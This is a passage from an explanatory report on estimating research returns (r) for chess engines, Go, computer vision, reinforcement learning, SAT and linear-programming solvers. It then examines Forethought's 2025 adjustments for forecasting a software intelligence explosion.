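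If λ is 0.7 instead of 1, the acceleration is more gradual, but r is still 1.25 rather than 0.7 times 1.25, because the historical data fix the ratio λ/β. Each doubling then takes 91% as long as the last, compared with 87% if λ is 1. (Davidson uses the letter r for 1/β and compares λ times r with 1, which is equivalent to comparing λ/β with 1.)

The penalty also affects how much AI researchers gain from thinking quickly. One researcher working 1,000 times as fast avoids the duplication of 1,000 people working in parallel. If λ is two thirds, this advantage is 1,000^(1/3), or tenfold. Davidson includes it as a separate one-time gain.

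In a review of the report, Kannegieter argued that a λ of 0.7 is too high for AI, because rival companies and countries keep their work secret and excited investors fund poor projects. Lowering λ to 0.1 in the online model moved full automation from 2040 to 2045 under the best-guess settings. A commenter replied that secrecy and uninformed investors are common in other fields too. Kannegieter agreed that neither is unique to AI but maintained that the hype is unusually strong. A λ of 0.1 is extreme, since doubling the number of researchers would then speed up progress by only 7%.

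## The chess engine Stockfish, and what is known for Go

Davidson had to work from average rates of progress over several years. Stockfish, a free chess engine, has far more detailed records because its volunteer developers publish their tests and results. Erdil and colleagues used these records to fit the full Jones law and got an r of about 0.83, slightly below 1. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software because the data are better. Some later models of AI progress also use this estimate. Go has no such records, and nobody appears to have published a value of r for it.

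### From rating points to efficiency

Chess engines have Elo ratings, like human players. The gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match, and a player 100 points ahead should score about 64%. Stockfish's developers track their progress by playing long matches between versions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the August 2020 matches consisted of 40,000 games, and in the single-processor games each side had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move.

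To estimate r, Erdil and colleagues needed efficiency rather than ratings. Engines play better when they have more time to think, so a rating gain is worth as much as some increase in speed. For a gain of ΔE points, they use

efficiency gain = exp(ΔE / 142.987)

For 100 points, the exponent is about 0.7 and the gain is a factor of 2.01, or about one doubling, so 200 points is about two doublings. The constant agrees with a measurement in *Useful data*, a page by the Stockfish developers, where a 1% increase in speed adds 1.43 points in games at the pace described above.

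Erdil and colleagues measure research input by counting the tests completed each day on Fishtest, Stockfish's testing system. When a developer proposes a change, volunteers' computers play the changed program against the unchanged one, and the developers keep the change only if it does well enough. Each test represents roughly one idea, and most ideas fail. According to the release notes for Stockfish 15, developers tested nearly 13,000 changes for that version and kept the best 200.

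The resulting dataset has 255 readings of efficiency from 2013 to 2024 and a daily series for tests, averaged over the previous 30 days. Efficiency jumped in August 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The first release with the network was about 130 points stronger than the previous one, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of chess results. By the formula, efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.5.

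### The fitted values

Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the Jones law that allows for sudden upward jumps. They obtained the standard errors by repeating the fit on 100 artificial datasets.

| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error | What the best fit means |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the number of tests makes progress 31% faster |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Each doubling of efficiency makes progress 28% slower |
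| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | Permanently doubling the number of tests eventually raises efficiency by 77% |

The estimate of r is a little more than one standard error below 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 12%, and the 90% interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.07. Erdil and colleagues therefore don't rule out a value above 1, and Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion.

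With an r of 0.825, progress would slow gradually. Given these exponents and full automation, each doubling of efficiency would take 6% longer than the one before. Ten doublings would take about 13 times as long as the first, compared with ten times if r were exactly 1.

Unlike the data for the US economy, the Stockfish data provide some evidence that the chosen input affects progress at all. The same test gives a p-value of 0.004 for Stockfish and 0.13 for the economy.

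Erdil and colleagues also fitted two models to the first 80% of the readings, one with λ set to zero and one with λ free, and compared how well each predicted the remaining 20%. The model with λ free did better by 2.79 nats, meaning it gave the later readings about 16 times as high a probability. They consider this a slight advantage and think that extra control variables or a different model could overturn the finding. They chose the 80% cutoff so that the data used for fitting would include the 2020 jump. With an earlier cutoff, both models would have given such a jump almost no probability, and the result would have depended on which gave it slightly more.

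### Why the growth-rate ratio gives 2.4

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value.

The ratio is too high when progress is slowing, as the fit implies it was here. At the fitted r of 0.825, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only 0.825 times as much growth in efficiency, or about 19% a year. Stockfish's efficiency was growing much faster than that at first, and its growth had still not slowed to that rate after a decade.

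Stockfish would have kept improving with a constant number of tests per day, but the ratio attributes all progress to the growth in testing. Leaving chance aside, the fitted exponents imply that Stockfish would have achieved roughly four fifths of its doublings even if the number of tests per day had never risen.

The neural network accounts for less of the discrepancy. The statistical fit can attribute part of the 2020 jump to chance, while an average includes all of it. But subtracting 130 points from the record only lowers efficiency growth to about 46% a year and the ratio to about 2.

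Many estimates for AI software are based only on a ratio. Davidson's value of 2.5 for ImageNet, before the halving, is about as high as the Stockfish ratio and comes from only seven years of progress. If its error were as large as Stockfish's, the true value would be about 0.9. But the size of the error depends on λ and on how much progress was slowing down, and neither can be inferred from two average growth rates. Chess has the largest error of the fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, though it is also the only kind of software for which they had enough data to check the ratio properly. A ratio of 2 or 3 in a young field is therefore weak evidence that r is above 1.

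### Doubts about the conversion

The standard error of 0.15 does not include error from converting ratings to efficiency, which could easily be larger. The developers recommend their figure of 1.43 points per 1% only for speedups of less than about 5%, but Erdil and colleagues apply the same relationship to a total gain of more than a hundredfold.

*Useful data* also includes direct measurements of how much extra time an older version needs to play as well as a newer one. In the slower games, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14. The formula converts this to a gain of 3.1 times, but the developers estimate that Stockfish 14 would need about 16 times as much time to match Stockfish 17. That estimate is an extrapolation, because the largest time advantage tested was eight times, and Stockfish 14 was still 46 points behind.

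If the formula had understated efficiency gains by the same proportion (in doublings) throughout Stockfish's history, β would be too high and r too low. Using a factor of 16 instead of 3.1 would raise r from 0.83 to about 2, and using a factor of 8 would raise it to about 1.5.

It is doubtful that the same correction applies to earlier years. Christiano and Shulman commissioned a comparison of Fritz and Stockfish. On modern hardware, the measured saving was 500-fold, while the formula gives about 270-fold. On old hardware, the measured saving was 100-fold, while the formula gives almost 1,100-fold. Corrections based on these two results would put r at about 0.9 and 0.5, respectively.

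There is some evidence that a rating point gained recently represents a larger efficiency gain than one gained earlier. In very fast games, a 20% difference in thinking time changed Stockfish 7's rating by about 38 points but Stockfish 15's by only about 25. Using a fixed constant to convert rating points to efficiency therefore makes progress appear to slow down more than it did, which biases r downwards.

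Ratings also depend on the test conditions. With a different set of opening positions, the gap between Stockfish 14 and 17 was 72 points instead of 164. In fast games, Stockfish 14 needed only about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17, so the newer program's advantage grows with available computation. For this reason, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes separate matches on old and new hardware.

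Together, these measurements make the 12% chance of an r above 1 look too low. The Stockfish data are compatible with values of r from about 0.5 to 2, depending on how one converts the ratings.

### Doubts about the input

The number of tests may depend on how promising the work looks. Volunteers might donate more computing time when Stockfish is improving quickly, in which case the data would exaggerate the effect of testing. Or developers might try more ideas when progress stalls, which would hide some of the effect. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that changes the input but has no other influence on progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but did not find a suitable candidate.

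Testing also uses computing as well as labour. Someone has to think of each change, but volunteers' computers then play the games that test it, about a billion in the year before Stockfish 15. By the time of Stockfish 16, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores. The labour-only r is therefore lower than 0.825, and would be about 0.41 if computing accounted for half of the effect of testing.

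Davidson replies to this kind of objection that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. This reply has little force for Stockfish, because Fishtest games are timed. A more efficient engine plays better moves in its 60 seconds, but the test takes about as long as before.

Fishtest also leaves out research done elsewhere. In late 2017, AlphaZero, a neural-network program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Stockfish adopted a neural network almost three years later, and its developers have since used data from Leela, another chess engine. Erdil and colleagues note that one could instead count everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, such a broad count often grows more slowly than a narrow one, which would lead to a higher r.

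Even a perfect estimate for chess might not apply to AI research. The chess data have an advantage over most other evidence because they measure the efficiency of running a program, as the simple model of an intelligence explosion requires. But Stockfish's developers are improving a small program with a single, clear measure of success, and they can test an idea in games that last a few minutes. AI researchers often need large training runs and may not agree on what counts as better. These differences suggest a lower r for AI. On the other hand, people had been improving chess programs for decades before the data begin, so they had probably found more of the easy gains than AI researchers have.

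### What is known for Go

The older evidence on Go comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which collects records of how fast algorithms improve. Go programs gained about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is the unit of handicap in Go, where a weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. At the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000, the winning program played against strong young teenagers. The handicap programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change over another three years. On an online Go server, the program Zen19 later gained close to one rank a year.

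Some of this progress came from faster computers. In experiments with several Go programs, each doubling of computation added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Grace concludes that hardware could account for about half of all progress, leaving the other half to software. If hardware speed doubled every two years, software efficiency did too. The growth-rate ratio would then exceed 1 only if research effort took longer than two years to double.

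Nobody knows whether it did. Grace wanted to relate progress to effort but found effort much harder to measure. Even when a chess program has a single author, it is unclear how much time that person spends on it and how many of the ideas come from other people. For Go, Grace lists the builders of the main programs, mostly individuals, pairs and university groups, but does not count them over time. Davidson's value of about 7 covers all six of Grace's areas, not just Go.

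The output data are rough as well. Hernandez and Brown point out that dividing progress between hardware and software took a lot of judgement. Grace warns that many such figures are probably optimistic, because people tend to measure and report on problems where progress is fast.

Neural networks later brought much larger gains. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero, which also plays Go, needed an eighth as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program from about a year earlier, to reach the same level. AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's, and it matched the older program after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. Hernandez and Brown caution that this was the work of one research group over a short time, so the rate of improvement is not comparable to a whole field's.

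Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, achieved a 50-fold reduction in computation over comparable methods. Wu's program, KataGo, trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and surpassed ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had trained for two weeks on thousands. Some of the techniques work only for Go, but much of the speedup came from general improvements. KataGo's later gains in strength do not measure efficiency, because its developers also used far more computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the original training at 513 processor-days and the later networks' training at over 15,000.

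Calculating r from any of these figures would require data on research effort. AlphaZero's eightfold gain is three doublings, but if the team stayed the same size that year, input growth was zero and the ratio of growth rates would be infinite. The newer results also can't extend Grace's series, because they measure the computation needed to train a program, while Grace's data measure how well programs played.

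## Computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solving and linear programming

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four fields with less detailed records than Stockfish's. For each field, they had only an average rate of progress over a period of 4 to 21 years. Two are branches of AI. Computer vision programs recognise what an image shows, and reinforcement learning programs learn by trial and error. The other two, SAT solving and linear programming, are older kinds of mathematical software. SAT solvers try to make a long logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements.

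Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting authors in OpenAlex, a database that labels academic papers by topic. For vision, they counted authors with a paper labelled both "computer vision" and "deep learning". They used one label for each of the other fields: "reinforcement learning", "boolean satisfiability problem" or "linear programming". The table shows their results, along with the growth in authors that their ratios imply.

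| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | r, growth-rate ratio | r, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

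All four medians are above 1. The probability that r is below 1 is between 5% and 25% for vision and for reinforcement learning, just under 50% for linear programming, and less than 5% for SAT solvers, where the whole interval lies above 1. Epoch AI says that none of the four results is statistically significant, but the SAT result is, at least by the usual 5% standard in a one-sided test. There is still good reason to distrust the SAT estimate, mainly because nobody measured the two-year doubling time.

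### How one data point narrows the prior

With only one growth rate per field, Erdil and colleagues relied on Bayesian updating. Their prior for both λ and β is a half-Cauchy distribution, which has the density

p(x) = 2 / (π(1 + x²)), for x > 0

Half of the probability lies below 1, and the 90% interval runs from 0.08 to 12.7. The density falls slowly at high values, so very large exponents remain possible. A computer then draws many combinations of λ, β, overall pace and noise, and gives more weight to those that make the observed progress likely.

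Linear programming shows why this rules out so many values of r. Over 20 years, the number of authors doubled about twice and efficiency rose ninefold, which is a little over three doublings. If growth was steady, an r of 10 would have produced about 21 doublings, a gain of roughly two million times, while an r of 0.1 would have produced a gain of only about 16%. Both are hard to reconcile with a ninefold gain, so most of the remaining probability is on values closer to 1.5.

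This narrowing depends on an assumption about how fast progress was at the start. Erdil and colleagues chose the time scale in their prior so that efficiency would typically start out growing r times as fast as the number of authors, because inputs and outputs have grown exponentially together in many fields. The growth-rate ratio relies on the same assumption, so it is not surprising that three of the medians are close to the ratios. With only one data point, progress that is slow relative to the prior also tends to lower the estimate of r.

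For linear programming, the median of 1.08 is closer to the prior's median of 1 than to the ratio of 1.51. This is probably because the number of authors and efficiency both grew least in this field, so chance could explain more of the result. A forecaster who treats 1.08 as a measurement is therefore relying heavily on the prior.

The estimates of the separate exponents are much less precise. For vision, the 90% interval is 0.29 to 6.02 for λ and 0.22 to 4.05 for β. All four medians for λ are above 1, and the one for SAT solvers is 2.14, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than four times faster. Most economists assume that λ is at most 1. The medians are high partly because the prior gives even odds that λ is above 1.

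The Bayesian estimates are therefore not an independent check on the ratios. Their main advantage is that they come with a range, but the range is calculated as if the doubling time and the author count were known, and both are very uncertain.

### Doubling times for vision and reinforcement learning

The nine-month figure for vision comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They collected published results for image-recognition models on ImageNet and estimated the computation used to train each one. They then fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on computation, the number of training images and the year of publication. They attributed the effect of a later year, with computation and images held constant, to better algorithms, and compared it with the effect of more computation to estimate how long algorithms took to provide the same gain as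 doubling computation.

The 95% interval for this doubling time is about 3.6 to 25 months. If the number of authors doubled every 13 months, that corresponds to a growth-rate ratio between 0.5 and 3.7. The published 90% interval for r, 0.82 to 2.42, is narrower, even though it should also include uncertainty about the exponents. The use of 90% rather than 95% is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

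The doubling time also depends on the accuracy chosen. According to the fitted equation, the computation needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88% halved every three weeks. Early models would have needed enormous computation to reach 88%, so almost all of the improvement counts as algorithmic. With the same author count, the ratio would be 1.7 at 60% accuracy and almost 20 at 88%.

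Hernandez and Brown's earlier doubling time of 16 months would give a ratio of only 0.8. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons why their doubling time is shorter. Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as their target, which is low by later standards. They also retrained old networks with modern software, which may have made them look more efficient than they originally were. Both points favour the shorter doubling time, but a forecaster interested in r still has no obvious way to decide which level of accuracy best represents AI research.

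The figure for reinforcement learning measures a different quantity, the number of video game frames a program had to play before it reached a given score. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, took these counts from training curves in published papers. The 11-month doubling time is for matching the median score of DQN, a program from 2015, across 57 Atari games.

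With three stronger Atari programs as targets, the doubling time was 10, 15 or 18 months. For simulated movement tasks in which the program receives the exact state of the simulation, it ranged from 5 to 24 months. If the number of authors doubles every 18 months, the ratio would be between 1.0 and 1.8 for the Atari targets and between 0.8 and 3.7 for the movement tasks.

Some of this progress also came mostly from tuning rather than new ideas. Researchers later made Rainbow, a program from 2017, more than ten times as efficient with very limited training data by changing only its training settings. Dorner says such tuning can bring large short-term gains but probably has diminishing returns. Progress on Atari was also uneven. It almost stopped in 2016, the best result for matching DQN dated from 2018, and no improvement on the full set of games was found in 2020.

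Several of the improvements reduce the number of frames needed by learning more from each one, which takes extra computation, in one extreme case 32 times as much. This matters for a software intelligence explosion because a program that needs half as many frames but twice as much computation per frame frees up no chips. Epoch AI notes that neither the vision data nor the reinforcement learning data exactly matches the simple model of full automation, which concerns the efficiency of running AI systems.

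### Linear programming and the choice of problems

Linear programming solvers are easier to compare because old and new versions can run on the same computer. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) did this in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, using three commercial solvers from around 2001 and five from around 2020. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. Both generations solved 56 of the 60 test problems within a day, and on these the new solvers were about nine times faster on average. That is a little over three doublings in 20 years, which gives the doubling time of 6.3 years.

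Koch and colleagues also tested mixed-integer problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. The new solvers were about 50 times faster on these. Using this figure with the same author count would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 2.7. The two kinds of problem are closely related, and the same companies' solvers handle both, so it is hard to say which figure better matches a count of everyone who writes about linear programming.

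The 50-fold gain covers only problems that the old solvers could finish. In one standard set of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers failed to solve 149 within a day, while the new ones typically solved those 149 in under two minutes. No finite speed-up can describe the change on problems that went from unsolvable to solvable. Counting each failure as taking the full time allowed gives an average speed-up across the set of 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. The corresponding ratios would be about 2.5 and 4. Koch and colleagues warn against such combined scores because researchers can make them almost as large as they like.

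The rate of progress also depends on the period chosen. An earlier study they cite found that linear programming algorithms became about a thousand times faster between 1987 and 2001, doubling in speed every 17 months, compared with every 6.3 years afterwards. Hernandez and Brown also describe an older 21-year record as showing steady progress faster than Moore's law. But they caution that the head of Gurobi, which sells solvers, designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains.

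A slowdown of this size suggests that linear programming was not improving at a steady rate. If progress was still slowing after 1998, the ratio of 1.51 is too high. Koch and colleagues report signs of diminishing returns, since each new idea helps with a smaller share of problems and there has been little theoretical progress on linear programming. They still expect solvers to keep improving.

### Where the SAT doubling time comes from

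The highest estimate is based on the weakest data. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared old and new solvers on old and new computers, giving each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number solved by three old solvers and by three new ones.

| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
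| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems, slightly more than the 80 that old solvers solved on the new computer. But if a problem counts as solved when any of a group's three solvers solved it, both groups solved 124. Fichte and colleagues found no clear winner and concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

The original study did not calculate a doubling time, so Erdil and colleagues derived one by combining Moore's law with the study's conclusion that software has contributed about as much as hardware. If hardware efficiency doubles every two years, software efficiency does too, which is a gain of about 1,400 times over the 21 years in the data.

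But real programs did not speed up that much. Koch and colleagues ran one old solver on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and a processor from about two decades later, and found that the newer machine was only about 20 times faster, a doubling every 4.6 years. If SAT software only matched this rate, the growth-rate ratio would fall from 4.2 to 1.8. If the 90% interval fell in the same proportion, it would run from about 0.55 to 3, and r would no longer be clearly above 1.

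This correction is rough, because Koch and colleagues did not test SAT solvers, which may benefit from new hardware to a different degree. Software may also have contributed more than hardware, which would be consistent with "at least as much". And the number of problems solved within 15 minutes does not translate directly into speed, because problems differ greatly in difficulty.

The results also suggest that the value of better software depends on the hardware. On the new computer, the new solvers solved 111 more problems than the old ones, but on the old computer they solved only 41 more. On the old computer, MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 solver competition, did worse than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect its developers tuned it for modern machines. If so, some of the gains that look like software progress would not have happened with a fixed stock of computers.

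### How the author count changes r

An author count is only a proxy for research effort, and its growth rate depends on who is counted. As with Stockfish, a narrower count usually grows faster in a young field, which gives a lower r.

The effect is largest for computer vision. Deep learning had only just become common in vision research in 2012, so the count that requires both labels starts low and then grows by about 89% a year. In the figures Davidson took from Besiroglu's dissertation, research input in computer vision grew by only 20% a year over roughly the same period. Combining these two input growth rates with the two doubling times for efficiency gives very different ratios.

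| Doubling time for efficiency | r with the narrow author count | r with Besiroglu's input |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.45 | 4.6 |
| 16 months | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Neither input measure is clearly right. People who worked on vision without deep learning probably contributed little to the later progress on ImageNet, which favours the narrow count. But vision researchers also borrowed ideas from the rest of machine learning, and a count limited to vision leaves out the people who developed those ideas.

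The count for reinforcement learning may be too broad, because the label covers the whole field and Dorner studied only programs that use deep neural networks. A count restricted to deep reinforcement learning would probably have grown faster between 2015 and 2019. If it had doubled every year, the ratio would be 1.1 instead of 1.66. If it had doubled every nine months, the ratio would be 0.8.

The mismatch is different for linear programming, where many authors solve practical problems without improving the solvers. Much of the progress that Koch and colleagues measured came from companies that don't reveal all their changes and whose developers may publish little. The ratio would be about 0.75 if the companies' research teams grew twice as fast as the author count, and about 3 if they grew half as fast.

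Erdil and colleagues acknowledge their results are sensitive to these choices. They had too little data to compare different inputs properly. With one average growth rate per field, every input that grows fits equally well once λ and β are adjusted.

### Comparison with chess, and newer data

Epoch AI puts more weight on its estimate for chess, even though it concerns a single program, Stockfish, because the data show how progress changed as the number of tests rose and fell. In the other four fields, nobody can check whether progress was slowing or whether research input had any effect.

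For Stockfish, the growth-rate ratio was nearly three times the fitted value. If the ratio were too high by the same factor in the other fields, only SAT solvers would still have an r above 1, at about 1.4, and the other three would fall between 0.5 and 0.6.

The error need not be the same in every field, though. The ratio becomes more accurate as efficiency growth approaches its long-run rate, which happens sooner when research input grows quickly. If λ were 0.39 in every field, as for Stockfish, the remaining gap to that rate would shrink by about 25% a year for vision, 18% for reinforcement learning, 9% for Stockfish and 3% for SAT solvers and linear programming. The ratio is therefore probably more reliable for vision than for chess, if the author count is right. Convergence is also faster for reinforcement learning, but it had only four years to take effect. For SAT solvers and linear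 programming, the ratio could still be far off after two decades.

The SAT and linear programming solvers have the more suitable measure of efficiency, because faster solvers do the same work with less computing, as AI researchers would have to do in the simple model.

The estimates for vision and reinforcement learning are also historical, covering image classifiers up to 2022 and mostly game-playing programs up to 2019, before AI companies concentrated their research on large language models. In 2025, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* re-estimated r for both fields using counts of papers, and again found central values above 1. The paper still had only average growth rates for efficiency, so its estimates don't show whether progress in either field has slowed.

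Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) raises doubts about what such growth rates measure. It argues that much of the progress in AI software may come from better data instead of better algorithms. It also suggests that a few innovations that work better in larger training runs may explain much of the measured efficiency gain. Gains from those innovations would be harder to repeat with a fixed stock of chips, so an r based on past progress would be too high for that scenario.

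Solvers have also kept improving. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, which were poorly suited to the sparse calculations involved. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers now use these processors effectively for linear programming. This makes software progress harder to separate from hardware progress, because the gain comes from new algorithms that help only on a different kind of chip.

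## Forethought's estimates of 2025

The estimates for vision, chess and mathematical solvers describe past progress by human researchers. In 2025, Forethought, a research group that studies AI strategy, used them to estimate r once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Its central values lie between about 1 and 1.2, and it puts the chance of accelerating progress between 30% and 60%. Forethought started mainly from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and then adjusted it, mostly by judgement. Some of the adjustments are large enough on their own to move r across 1.

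### Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2

Forethought published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, on 26 March 2025. They start from Epoch AI's central estimates for five kinds of software and consider the vision estimate the most relevant. The chess engine and the two kinds of solver don't depend on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns data instead of computation.

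Eth and Davidson also give a rough estimate for algorithms in general. In a survey of many classes of algorithm, the median class became 28% more efficient each year on problems with a billion items. They use the growth of computer science in the United States between 1970 and 2014 as a proxy for research effort. Over that period, programming jobs grew about 12-fold and bachelor's degrees in the subject about 25-fold, both roughly 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise readers to treat this value with particular caution. Few programmers or graduates invent algorithms, and Davidson's 2023 report had derived an r of 2.5 from the same survey.

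Eth and Davidson then raise the estimates for two reasons. First, better training algorithms combine with improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools. They think this could double r, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements were worth a threefold increase in training computation each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms. Second, software research also produces new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss. They suggest this might double r again, but they have no measurement for it. Their best guess for r at present is about 1 to 4.

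That range is for a period when computing power was growing quickly. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, Forethought halves it to between 0.5 and 2, but gives no calculation to support this. The lower end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the upper end if researchers can get far with methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts.

In a footnote, Eth and Davidson give a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion, assuming computing hardware stays constant and people do not slow things down. They were reluctant to publish a number in case readers attached too much importance to it. If r were equally likely to fall in each half of their range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r exceeds 1 would be exactly 50%.

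Training a new AI system takes months, which could hold back progress even if r is above 1. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because AI developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each run takes 75% as long as the one before, infinitely many runs would fit into eight months.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

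Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a more detailed calculation in the August version of Forethought's paper on how fast and how large such an explosion would be. They define a doubling of software as any improvement that helps AI research as much as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. A smarter AI researcher therefore counts as several ordinary ones. The table shows how they get from the value for computer vision to their final estimate.

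| Reason for the adjustment | Multiplier | r afterwards | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, computer vision | – | 1.4 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| AI also improves after its main training | 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
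| Hardware stays at a fixed scale | 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measurements of progress in vision |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 | A guess about how far away the limits are |

The two increases multiply r by 2.9 and the three reductions multiply it by 0.3, so together they almost cancel out.

Forethought starts from the vision estimate because it considers the vision data the best available, but Epoch AI itself puts more weight on chess. Applying the same multipliers to the chess estimate of 0.83 would give a final r of about 0.7, though some of them do not suit chess because the chess data already measure the efficiency of running a program.

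**Capability.** When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can use the same computation to train a better model, which does more useful work per unit of computation. Forethought also assumes that the company can run this model with √2 times less computation, which adds half a doubling. Including that half, small machine-learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives the experiments more weight and settles on 2. This adjustment has more evidence than most of the others, but the evidence is indirect. The experiments used toy problems, and differences between human workers may be a poor guide to differences between AI models.

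Forethought says that improvements after training could make a big difference, for instance by letting models think faster, but might also run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. It does not derive its multiplier of 1.45 for these improvements. Elsewhere in the paper, it assumes that they shorten the doubling time of training efficiency from eight or nine months to six, which implies a similar multiplier but is also a judgement. Using a multiplier of 2, based on the doubling that Eth and Davidson infer from Anthropic's figures, would raise the final r to about 1.65.

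**Computing for experiments.** Forethought reduces r by only a quarter to account for a fixed stock of chips, arguing that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown with the supply of computing, so researchers can't do many more such experiments than before.

In the paper's own model, computing accounts for half of research progress (a compute share of 0.5). If useful computing for experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, the right reduction would be a half, and the final r would be 0.8. The paper's reduction of a quarter is right only if useful computing grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. Total computing grew much faster than that, so the estimate relies heavily on the claim that most of the growth did not add useful experiments.

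**Fixed hardware scale.** This reduction reflects the same concern Christiano raised about Davidson's earlier estimates, that much past progress came from adapting software to larger computers. To estimate the effect, Forethought compares OpenAI's 16-month doubling time for image recognition with Epoch AI's nine months. OpenAI's figure is for one fixed level of accuracy, so it should exclude gains that appear only at larger scales. Forethought notes that the scale is still not quite fixed, because the computation needed to reach that accuracy falls over time, and that progress at a truly fixed scale might be slightly faster.

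Scale probably does not explain the gap between the two figures. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute it to how OpenAI made its measurement, and their own doubling time for a fixed 60% accuracy is slightly under nine months, rather than nearly twice as long. Some reduction for fixed hardware still seems reasonable, but these data do not show that it should be as large as 9/16.

Most technologies have a lower r than AI software, and Forethought expects software to become more like them as it matures. As in Davidson's 2023 model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If those limits are ten tenfold improvements away, an r of 1.7 falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. Forethought allows for three such improvements by 2030, so it subtracts 0.51 from r.

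The distance to the limits is largely a guess. Forethought supposes that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, compared with an estimated 10²⁴ for everything a person learns by about the age of 30. The gap is four tenfold improvements, give or take two. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more for improvements beyond the human brain, for a total of 6 to 16 tenfold improvements. The final r would be 0.85 at a distance of 6 and about 1.4 at 16.

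With a distance of ten, r drops below 1 after about four tenfold improvements. An explosion is therefore more likely if AI fully automates the research soon, while much of the possible progress remains, as Eth and Davidson also point out.

### How much each step matters

The next table shows the final r if one adjustment is dropped or halved. For example, halving the adjustment for capability means raising r by 50% instead of 100%. In every row, the chance that r exceeds 1 is based on an assumed range from a third of the central value to three times it, as in Forethought's estimate.

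| Adjustment | r if dropped | Chance that r exceeds 1 | r if halved | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | 1.2 | 58% | 1.2 | 58% |
| Capability | 0.6 | 27% | 0.9 | 45% |
| Improvements after training | 0.83 | 41% | 1.01 | 51% |
| Computing for experiments | 1.6 | 71% | 1.4 | 65% |
| Fixed hardware scale | 2.1 | 84% | 1.67 | 73% |
| Limits of software | 1.7 | 74% | 1.46 | 67% |

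Without the two increases, r would be about 0.4, with about a 10% chance of exceeding 1. Without the reductions, r would be about 4, and the whole range would be above 1.

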